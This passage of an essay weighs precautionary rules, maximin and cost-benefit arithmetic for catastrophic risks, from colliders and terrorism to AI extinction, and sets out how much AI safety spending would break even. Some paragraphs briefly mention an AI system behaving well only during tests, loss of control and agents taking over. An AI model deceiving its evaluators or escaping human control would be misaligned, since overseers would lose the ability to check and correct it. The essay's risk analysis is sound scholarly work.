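That difficulty arises in most real disputes. A rule that applies only when precautions are nearly free is close to trivial, because everyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Strict limits on greenhouse gases would raise energy prices and could increase poverty, so Sunstein does not accept that people should care little about what they give up. He also notes that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, two favourite examples of maximin's defenders, now look badly out of date.

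Sunstein applies the same reasoning to AI. He writes that if strong precautions against AI are justified, one reason is that the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. But he also warns that removing AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". So AI may well meet the first and third of Rawls's conditions, but on Sunstein's account it does not meet the second.

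Analysts often have some information about costs and benefits. Sunstein imagines a technology, perhaps some use of AI, that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of anywhere from $600 million to $500 billion. Break-even analysis shows, without any probabilities, that a ban would be a mistake, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Break-even analysis fails when the possible harm runs from zero to human extinction, the possible benefit runs from zero to trillions of dollars, and nobody can say anything about the odds. Officials can wait for better information, but delay can also be deadly, as it was in the coronavirus pandemic. Officials who wait because they know too little will also find it hard to estimate what they will lose by waiting.

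Elster, who defends applying maximin to nuclear power, thinks that when the alternatives have equally good best outcomes, it is rational under uncertainty to act "as if the worst that can happen is bound to happen". Apart from that condition, this is very close to what Cheney reportedly said. Gardiner requires the threat to be realistic, but his view is still similar to Cheney's, because calling a threat realistic means judging that its probability is above some minimum, and maximin gives full weight to any threat above it. Cheney's minimum was one percent, while Gardiner doesn't give a number.

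### An expected loss without limit

As the loss from a disaster approaches all income, the multiplier 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) grows without limit. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman combined this feature with a heavy-tailed distribution to derive what he called the dismal theorem, which he applied to climate change.

Weitzman began with scientists' limited evidence about how far the planet will warm, which also leaves them unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread. To allow for this, they have to average over all the spreads that fit the evidence. A few of those spreads are very wide, and including them makes the probability of extreme warming fall slowly as the warming gets worse, a pattern called a heavy tail.

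Extreme warming could reduce consumption, meaning the goods and services that people use, to a small fraction of today's level. If an extra dollar is worth four times as much each time income halves, then reducing consumption to a tenth of its normal level does about 10 units of harm, and reducing it to a hundredth does about 100. In this invented example, the heavy tail makes each level of disaster ten times less likely than the one before, and the thinner tail makes it 100 times less likely:

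| Consumption left | Harm | Chance with a heavy tail | Added to expected loss | Chance with a thinner tail | Added to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

With the heavy tail, every further row adds another 0.1. The rows never end, so the total grows without limit, and society should apparently pay any price to reduce the danger. With the thinner tail, each row adds less than the one before, and the total never exceeds about 0.11.

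William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the harm has any ceiling, the expected loss is finite however heavy the tail. Nordhaus also thought that unlimited harm had absurd implications, because people would then have to pay almost everything they own to remove an infinitesimal chance of extinction.

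Weitzman did not think any society would really pay an infinite price. He got a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to the value people place on avoiding death, but the answer is very sensitive to the minimum chosen. His theorem is a good reason to distrust a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the extreme cases, but it does not show how much to spend on preventing them.

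An infinite loss also makes the result depend on distinctions nobody can draw. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, considered how a court should handle a claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Two physicists had found no risk "of any significance whatsoever". Johnson points out that the expected loss is zero if they meant a probability of zero, but infinite if they meant one in a trillion and the loss of the Earth counts as infinite. In the second case, no benefit could justify the experiment.

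### Posner's collider

Richard Posner, then a federal judge, avoided this problem in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* by putting a finite price on extinction. He examined the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an older machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory that smashes gold nuclei together. A few people feared that the collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert the matter it touched into more of itself until it consumed the planet.

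Posner assumed that the chance of this was one in 10 million a year, or about one in a million over ten years. He valued each of the world's six billion people at $50,000, which gives $300 trillion, and doubled the total as a rough allowance for future generations. Discounting future losses brought the $600 trillion down to $500 trillion. The collider would cost $1.7 billion to build and run, and he put its benefits at $2.1 billion. The rest of the calculation is short:

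expected loss = 10 × (1 ÷ 10 million) × $500 trillion = $500 million

net benefit = $2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − $0.5 billion = −$0.1 billion

Posner therefore suggested that the experiment might not be worth running. But Johnson notes that Posner had "plucked" his estimate of the benefits "out of the air". That estimate was $250 million a year before discounting. Johnson picked $350 million instead, and valued a life at $35,000. These equally defensible guesses turned the loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have left out the doubling for future generations, but including it would only reduce the gain to about $950 million.

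He also objects to the $50,000. Studies of wages suggested a value of about $5 million per life, but Posner argued that people would pay disproportionately little to avoid extremely small risks. Johnson replies that a death is just as bad whether it was likely or unlikely, so the lower value only builds people's irrationality into the calculation. Using $5 million changes the result far more than his own guesses did:

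| Assumptions | Benefits | Costs | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Johnson's alternative, with the doubling restored | $3.0 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.35 billion | +$0.95 billion |
| Posner's, with $5 million per life and no future generations | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $30 billion | −$29.6 billion |

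A person would pay five cents to remove a one-in-a-million chance that the collider will destroy the Earth if a life is valued at $50,000, and $5 if it is valued at $5 million. Neither value is clearly irrational, but the choice between them changes the expected loss by a factor of 100.

Counting future generations can change it much more. Johnson multiplies $129,000 for a year of life by six billion people and the five billion years before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, to get a loss of $3.87 septillion (3.87 × 10²⁴). But he also observes that American tort law generally awards nothing for death itself, as opposed to the victim's suffering and the family's loss, so by that standard an instant end to the world would cost nothing.

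In Posner's defence, he thought $250 million a year was a gross exaggeration of the benefits, and he wanted to show that the collider failed even with generous assumptions. That defence works only if the probability is right. With his other numbers, the collider breaks even at an annual risk of one in 12.5 million, so his conclusion depends on distinguishing that risk from one in 10 million, which no physicist could do. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports several upper limits that physicists had calculated for the danger. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, so the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years and the rate at which astronomers see stars explode provide some evidence that the collisions are safe. The limits on the risk over ten years ranged from 2 in 100 billion to one in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. In Posner's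 calculation, the lowest implies an expected loss of $10,000 and the highest $5 billion. These figures show only how large the risk could be, so it could also be zero, as current theory suggests.

### One chance in a quadrillion

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought his colleagues had been far too relaxed. One group at first said that an upper limit of roughly one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after he criticised it. As he understood it, though, the US government had relied partly on the original version when it allowed the experiments to go ahead, and the laboratory never sought new approval based on the revised one.

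Another group's main limit on the risk was 2 in 100 million over ten years. With six billion people alive, that is an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. Kent argues that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. A risk-averse society should dislike a gamble at least as much as a certain loss with the same expected toll, so a risk at that limit should also be unacceptable. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But Mueller and Stewart use the same multiplication to argue for spending less on security, and anyone who accepts it when it makes a danger look small should accept it here too.

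Kent then looked for a stricter standard in existing policy. British guidelines on nuclear waste set a target of less than one in a million a year for the risk of certain accidents, which would typically kill about five people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than five, so a consistent policy would require the annual risk of human extinction to be a billion times smaller, well below one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). Kent also allowed for future generations. If about 10 billion people are alive at any time, each living 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is roughly ten million times the number alive today, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

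These limits reflect the British guidelines more than the value of the experiment. At the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing five people is an expected loss of $71 a year, and a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of killing six billion people is an expected loss of about $85 a year. If only people now alive count, a rule that stops a valuable experiment to avoid an $85 loss is inconsistent with cost-benefit analysis. If future lives count equally, the expected loss is about $1.4 billion a year, and the collider fails a cost-benefit test by a wide margin on Posner's estimate of its benefits. Kent thinks future lives should count equally, but he calls this controversial and says policy should follow the majority's view.

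He concedes part of the cost-benefit objection. The experiment might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that is not necessarily much smaller than one in a quadrillion. But he does not accept that the strict limits would stop research, and suggests that further theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have greatly reduced the uncertainty about the collider.

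They probably could not have reduced it enough. A safety argument is only as reliable as the people who make it, and Johnson lists cases in which highly trained people overlooked a fatal flaw, including the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. If even one such argument in a billion is wrong, no argument can by itself establish that a risk is below one in a quadrillion. In practice, Kent's limit would therefore forbid any experiment if someone could describe a way for it to cause extinction that the laws of physics do not completely rule out. The limit is thus a strong precautionary principle, although Kent reaches it by taking small probabilities seriously.

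His procedural advice is easier to follow. He wants governments to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes an experiment, and to consult experts who have no stake in it. Johnson similarly thinks that judges who cannot assess the physics can still look for bias, groupthink and careless work among the physicists. Neither suggestion requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

### How close these rules come to the doctrine

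Sunstein's two principles differ in practice from the one percent doctrine because their advice depends on how likely the danger is. If a danger turns out to be a tenth as likely as officials thought, the expected benefit of a safety margin also falls to a tenth, and the case for waiting usually weakens. Under maximin, or with an infinite loss, the advice stays the same however far the probability falls, as long as it remains above zero or above the minimum for a threat to count as realistic. Those rules amount to the one percent doctrine with a threshold that may be far below one percent.

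They also share its tendency to recommend contradictory actions. Sunstein points out that new technologies may offer "miracles", meaning small or unknown chances of enormous benefits, the opposite of worst cases. An advanced AI system might kill everyone, but it might also help to stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. Someone who gives infinite weight to extinction must then both build the system and refuse to build it. Weighting each outcome by its probability avoids this contradiction, though Posner's example shows that the result may deserve little confidence.

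Whether maximin could apply to AI depends partly on how informative p(doom) estimates are. If experts' figures show even roughly that the probability lies between, say, one in 1,000 and one in ten, break-even analysis can use that range, and a rule that ignores probability is unnecessary. If the figures are no more informative than the odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, maximin becomes a candidate. But giving up AI would still mean giving up large gains, so Rawls's argument would support only precautions that remove the worst outcomes while preserving most of those gains.

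## The view that AI catastrophe resembles the exaggerated terrorist threat

A sceptic can describe the alarm about AI in much the same terms Mueller and Stewart used for counterterrorism after 2001. On this view, people imagine a dreadful outcome that has never happened, and nobody can show how likely it is. They treat the uncertainty as a reason to act and ask for costly measures that restrict people who have done no harm. Some of those who raise the alarm gain money or influence from it, and cheaper precautions that would help against many dangers get less attention.

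Few of the writers who make these points mention terrorism. One exception is *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use it to warn about government powers. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor also link the growth of FBI surveillance to the attacks that followed the invention of dynamite. These examples show how governments react to frightening technologies, but not how likely an AI catastrophe is.

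The blogger titotal compares the two dangers statistically in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* and finds that extrapolating from past deaths works for terrorism but not for AI. AI has killed too few people to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that worry people. A sceptic therefore can't simply apply the comparison with bathtub drownings to AI.

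### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor make their main argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. But they think a government owes people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that no forecaster can supply any.

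An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans, or whether people would lose control of it.

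A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can extrapolate from these to estimate how often large ones occur, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the resulting AI. Forecasters therefore rely on their own judgement, and their estimates can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

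Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimates of small risks, because no realistic record would expose someone who exaggerates them. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other never goes below one percent. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from zero to 100 percent. Their methods differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference in method. Under the Brier score, which penalises the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, the better forecaster would need about a trillion questions to have a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead.

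The test needs a trillion questions mostly because the two forecasters answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 would be enough. If every question were also about an event with a true probability below one percent, about 1,000 would be enough, because the exaggerator would predict ten events and only about five would happen. A forecasting record can therefore reveal exaggeration about rare events. But it still can't show that skill at forecasting coups or earthquakes carries over to AI, so that part of the argument holds.

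Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A high p(doom) can also signal commitment to the cause. Scoring rules also encourage higher forecasts, since the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster will report the higher end of her range.

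In a cost-benefit analysis, however, leaning towards the high end can be correct. If a forecaster thinks probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in ten are equally likely to be right, her overall probability is about 5 percent, which is the figure to use when calculating expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom.

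Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unprecedented events can still be useful to policymakers. Forecasts about AI's progress, for instance, show which forecasters are usually right. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of progress can be useful, provided the milestones matter outside a benchmark. They disagree with Hickman over whether success in forecasting milestones is evidence that someone can forecast extinction.

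Mueller and Stewart criticised officials for leaving probability out of their decisions about terrorism, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to ignore the existing estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They acknowledge that even a one percent chance of billions of deaths would, by ordinary multiplication, justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Anyone who uses cost-benefit analysis to argue against alarm about AI has to dispute the size of the probability, and cannot also say that the probability is meaningless.

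Readers who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. One reader imagined reliable news that aliens would arrive in 20 years, and argued that "don't worry" would be a poor response even with no reference class or theory. Another argued that any choice between policies reflects a judgement about likelihood, even if the person choosing refuses to give a number.

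According to a further comment, forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to use in the road barrier formula, which requires the probability of harm without the safety measure. Nobody can say what that baseline is for AI, because making a system do what its user wants is both a safety measure and part of making a good product. Two forecasters may both give 5 percent even though one assumes strenuous precautions and the other assumes none.

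Sceptics' own estimates are also sensitive to their assumptions. One reader multiplied the probabilities of five conditions: someone builds AI as capable as people (95 percent), builds powerful agents before controlling them is trivially easy (65 percent), fails to control them (20 percent), the agents are able to take over (50 percent), and no well-behaved AI stops them (15 percent). The product is about one percent, and he wanted to go lower, partly because the prediction reminded him of doomsday cults. Raising the last three figures to 50, 80 and 50 percent gives 12 percent. Another reader answered that there are many routes to disaster and many companies, so a single failure might be enough. Mueller and Bunn disagreed about nuclear terrorism in much the same way.

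### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while people stay in control. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements effectively ruled out an impact.

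By this definition, Cheney's fear about the Pakistani scientists was speculative too, because an investigation could settle it. A speculative risk is not necessarily zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want AI's risks to be investigated. They want governments to fund research on those risks, require companies to report failures and protect whistleblowers.

They doubt that a dangerous system would get far. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be shut down and redesigned immediately, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. A cleverer system might behave well only during tests, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it. This argument depends on developers catching the deception in time and being willing to act on it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a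 technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier technologies.

Resilience means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it, for example by repairing weak software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and setting up early warning systems. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge is already widespread. They also think it would make many users dependent on a few models, so a single flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

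Similarly, Mueller and Stewart preferred detectives to air marshals because detectives can work on any kind of plot. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that government intervention needs a stronger justification the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have long worked on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained the most from them because they had better access to their own systems. The transition was still painful, and 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

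That essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's economic effects but feared its use in cyberattacks and biological attacks. Those are mainly dangers of misuse, for which resilience seems a sensible policy. Resilience is harder to apply to loss of control, because it requires people who can still repair the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures they prefer, such as releasing open models, could make an uncontrollable AI harder to contain. They would pursue these measures cautiously and change course if necessary. But accepting that danger means judging it small, and they say nobody has good grounds for putting a number on it.

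### Known benefits and speculative harm

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's known benefits outweigh a speculative harm. By contrast, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments have a legal duty to regulate AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle. They say experts generally agree that the risk of extinction is above zero, though not on its size. Because extinction would be irreversible, they argue, the precautionary principle forbids governments to use this uncertainty as an excuse for delay.

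McGinnis's argument is strongest for AI that people already use. A rule that applied only to much more powerful systems would preserve the benefits of current AI, and the benefits of the more powerful systems are as speculative as their dangers. The precautionary argument has a similar weakness. A duty that begins at any risk above zero has a lower threshold than Cheney's one percent, and it would arguably have applied to the Brookhaven collider. To avoid repeating his mistake, the duty would have to grow or shrink with the probability of the harm and the cost of preventing it.

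This dispute arose in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Druzin and colleagues note that an official analysis of the bill referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from such models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites their demand for evidence as an example of how such demands can go wrong.

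After Iraq, politicians would understandably want evidence before acting, but if they wait for the catastrophe itself, the evidence will come too late. A reasonable standard would have to accept evidence from smaller failures, experiments or well-tested theory.

### Schneier on worst cases

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), the security analyst Bruce Schneier attacked the habit of imagining the worst outcome and acting as if it were certain. His main example was terrorism. Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012) presented his argument alongside Cheney's remark.

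Schneier calls worst-case thinking "possibilistic thinking", as opposed to thinking about probabilities. He objects that it ignores half of the cost-benefit comparison and requires proof that the worst outcome is impossible. Like the certainty rule, it can support opposite policies, because a nuclear power plant might melt down, but a society without one might run short of power and collapse. It also rewards ignorance, because people fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine.

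These objections apply to anyone who would stop AI merely because it could conceivably kill everyone. They are much weaker against someone who gives a probability, defends it and accounts for what would be lost by stopping. Schneier also says that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. This rule puts the burden of proof on people who propose new airport security precautions, but it could also put it on AI companies, since they are arguably the ones making the change. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden on those who would restrict the companies.

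In May 2023, Schneier signed a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two days after the statement's release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a post on his website, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk to take seriously without panicking, and he agreed with that. He called spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and said he should learn not to sign group statements.

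Schneier has since praised a book that argues for the view he rejected. In his endorsement of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls it a sober book on "the very real risks of AI" and says that sceptics and believers both need to understand its arguments, but he does not say he agrees that AI will kill everyone. In July 2026, he and Nathan Sanders published an essay in The Guardian under a heading that described the concentration of wealth and power by AI companies as "society's greatest risk". He apparently still worries more about what powerful people will do with AI than about AI escaping their control.

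His explanation shows that not everyone who signed the 2023 statement feared extinction. It is weak evidence about the other signatories, many of whom have stated much greater fears.

### Who gains from the alarm

Security agencies gained money and powers from the fear of terrorism. When Schneier (2011) posted Mueller and Stewart's findings in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*, some of his readers blamed greed. Another argued, more plausibly, that officials are blamed more for a single attack than for wasting a trillion dollars. Officials in that position will overspend even if they are honest and gain nothing from a larger budget.

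The heads of AI companies have different incentives. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Los Angeles Times's *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. The blog Pixel Envy called it self-serving, though its author conceded he might be too cynical. Warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power, and rules that a large company can afford to follow may keep out smaller rivals. The alarm can also bring donations to safety organisations and authority to governments.

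Other people gain from dismissing the danger. Developers avoid rules, investors avoid delays and politicians can promise growth. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the opponents of SB 1047 included companies acting in their own interest and scholars who thought the government was overstepping its authority. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible people in the debate became prominent in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. By 2025 and 2026, he says, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions instead. Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments respond to both the dangers and the opportunities.

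A person's motives affect how strongly their statements count as evidence. Suppose the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real. If a company would warn of it 80 percent of the time when it is real and 60 percent of the time when it is not, the company's warning raises the probability only to 13 percent. If a scientist with nothing to gain would warn 50 percent of the time when it is real and 5 percent of the time when it is not, her warning raises the probability to 53 percent. Reassurance is also weaker evidence when it comes from people who profit from it.

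But motive has no bearing on an argument or experiment that others can check. Anyone could examine Mueller and Stewart's calculations, so they did not need to show that officials were greedy. Al-Qaeda was also a real organisation, however much the agencies gained from fear of it.

### Cheney's sentence applied to AI

The clearest use of Cheney's rule for AI comes from someone who accepts it, a commenter in an online discussion among people interested in AI risk. He thought even a one percent chance of doom was "worth dropping everything in your life for". Crediting both Batman and Dick Cheney, he said that if there was a one percent chance that AI would destroy humanity, "we have to treat it as an absolute certainty". Another commenter wrote that he did not much care how likely doom was, because the downside was so extreme.

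A third commenter objected that other threats to humanity were more than one percent likely, so if AI's risk was only one percent, people should work on something else. The man who had quoted Cheney answered that pandemics and meteors each had less than a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, and that climate change had no chance of doing so. On those figures, AI is the only danger above his threshold, so he can follow the rule without having to drop everything for several causes at once. But he gave no evidence for the figures and did not consider whether stopping AI might carry a one percent danger of its own.

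In the discussion of expected loss that followed, one participant guessed that work on AI risk becomes about as valuable as giving to the best charities when the chance of doom reaches one in 10,000. Another calculated that, with eight billion people alive, such a chance amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Unlike Cheney's rule, this calculation gives a threat less weight as its probability falls. Some members of this small community therefore avoid the probability neglect that others show.

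Many of the people most alarmed about AI do not argue from a small probability. David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that without a change of course extinction is "more likely than not". He suggests the most robust way to stop the race to build superhuman AI would be to stop making advanced AI chips. If he is wrong, his mistake is more like the Bush administration's overconfidence about Iraqi weapons than the one percent doctrine, and a sceptic has to dispute his evidence.

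## The view that AI safety spending passes the test

Several writers have argued that the expected loss from extinction is enough to justify a large AI safety budget. They use the same cost-benefit methods that Mueller and Stewart used against the homeland security budget, so the case for more spending does not need the one percent doctrine.

### The terrorism formula with a larger loss

Mueller and Stewart did not apply their formula (probability × loss × risk reduction) to AI, and the figures in this example are an illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose an AI catastrophe killed all 330 million Americans. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $3.3 quadrillion, or 660 times the loss they assumed for a nuclear explosion at Grand Central. If the cost is still $75 billion a year and the risk reduction is still 45 percent, the break-even probability is:

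$75 billion ÷ ($3.3 quadrillion × 0.45) = about 1 in 20,000 a year

For the nuclear explosion, the break-even chance was 3.3 percent a year. An official who puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 10,000 could therefore approve the budget without exaggerating. If the chance were one percent, the yearly benefit would be nearly $15 trillion, about half of what the American economy produces in a year. The certainty rule would multiply that benefit by 100 and justify spending about 50 times what the economy produces.

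The 45 percent figure is harder to apply to AI. Mueller and Stewart meant it as a generous guess at how much risk is removed by guards, scanners and detectives, whose work people understand fairly well. If an AI safety programme removed only 1 percent of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 440 a year, and if it removed only 0.1 percent, to about 1 in 44.

### What the government's own rules imply

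*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, applies the American government's usual cost-benefit rules to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They count only catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion, and the items they price come to about $320 billion. Most of this is for biological defence, including $122 billion for a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion.

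"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" takes its probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if it is constant. An American's average chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years would then be about one percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

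Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 to 1.75 percent, which would save an average of 181,500 American lives. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation was using in 2021. They also suppose that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount that benefit by 7 percent a year:

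181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The package would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1, and that the benefits would then be more than five times the cost.

Most of these assumptions are cautious, but the result depends on the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. This explains what the number means but gives little reason to believe it.

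The evidence is better for the pandemic measures than for the AI measures. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost. Those measures could pass the test even if nothing worse than Covid ever happened. AI has had no comparable disaster, so the case for the AI measures depends on a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

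AI safety measures are cheap. By Shulman and Thornley's method, spending $10 billion on them would break even if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out on purpose. If everyone who might ever live counted equally, governments would have to impose extreme sacrifices on their citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Kent's limits on collider experiments would do the same. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would reject such a policy and that their argument does not need it. About 80 percent of the years of American life saved would go to people already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion.

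### How much of national income

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from Covid, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a one percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over ten years, that is about 12 percent of income a year, assuming the money would remove the whole risk.

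To allow for money that removes only part of the risk, Jones builds a model with a single moment of danger ten years from now. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and safety. In his baseline case, the chance of extinction is 1 percent if they spend nothing, and no amount of money can bring it below 0.5 percent. A full year's GDP removes half of the part that money can remove:

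remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of years' GDP spent

Spending one year's worth of GDP lowers the risk to 0.75 percent, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625 percent. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent.

Because he is unsure of the inputs, he also ran ten million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. Those results count only people now alive. Giving some weight to a future population as large as today's raises the average to 18.4 percent.

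In a third of the runs, the best policy was to spend nothing. Starting from the baseline, this happens if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if either the removable share or the effect of each dollar is a fifth as large.

The baseline result conflicts with Jones's starting point. If removing the whole risk is worth about 12 percent of income a year, removing a third of it cannot be worth 15.8 percent. Spending 15.8 percent for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The recommended programme would therefore cost about four times what its benefits are worth.

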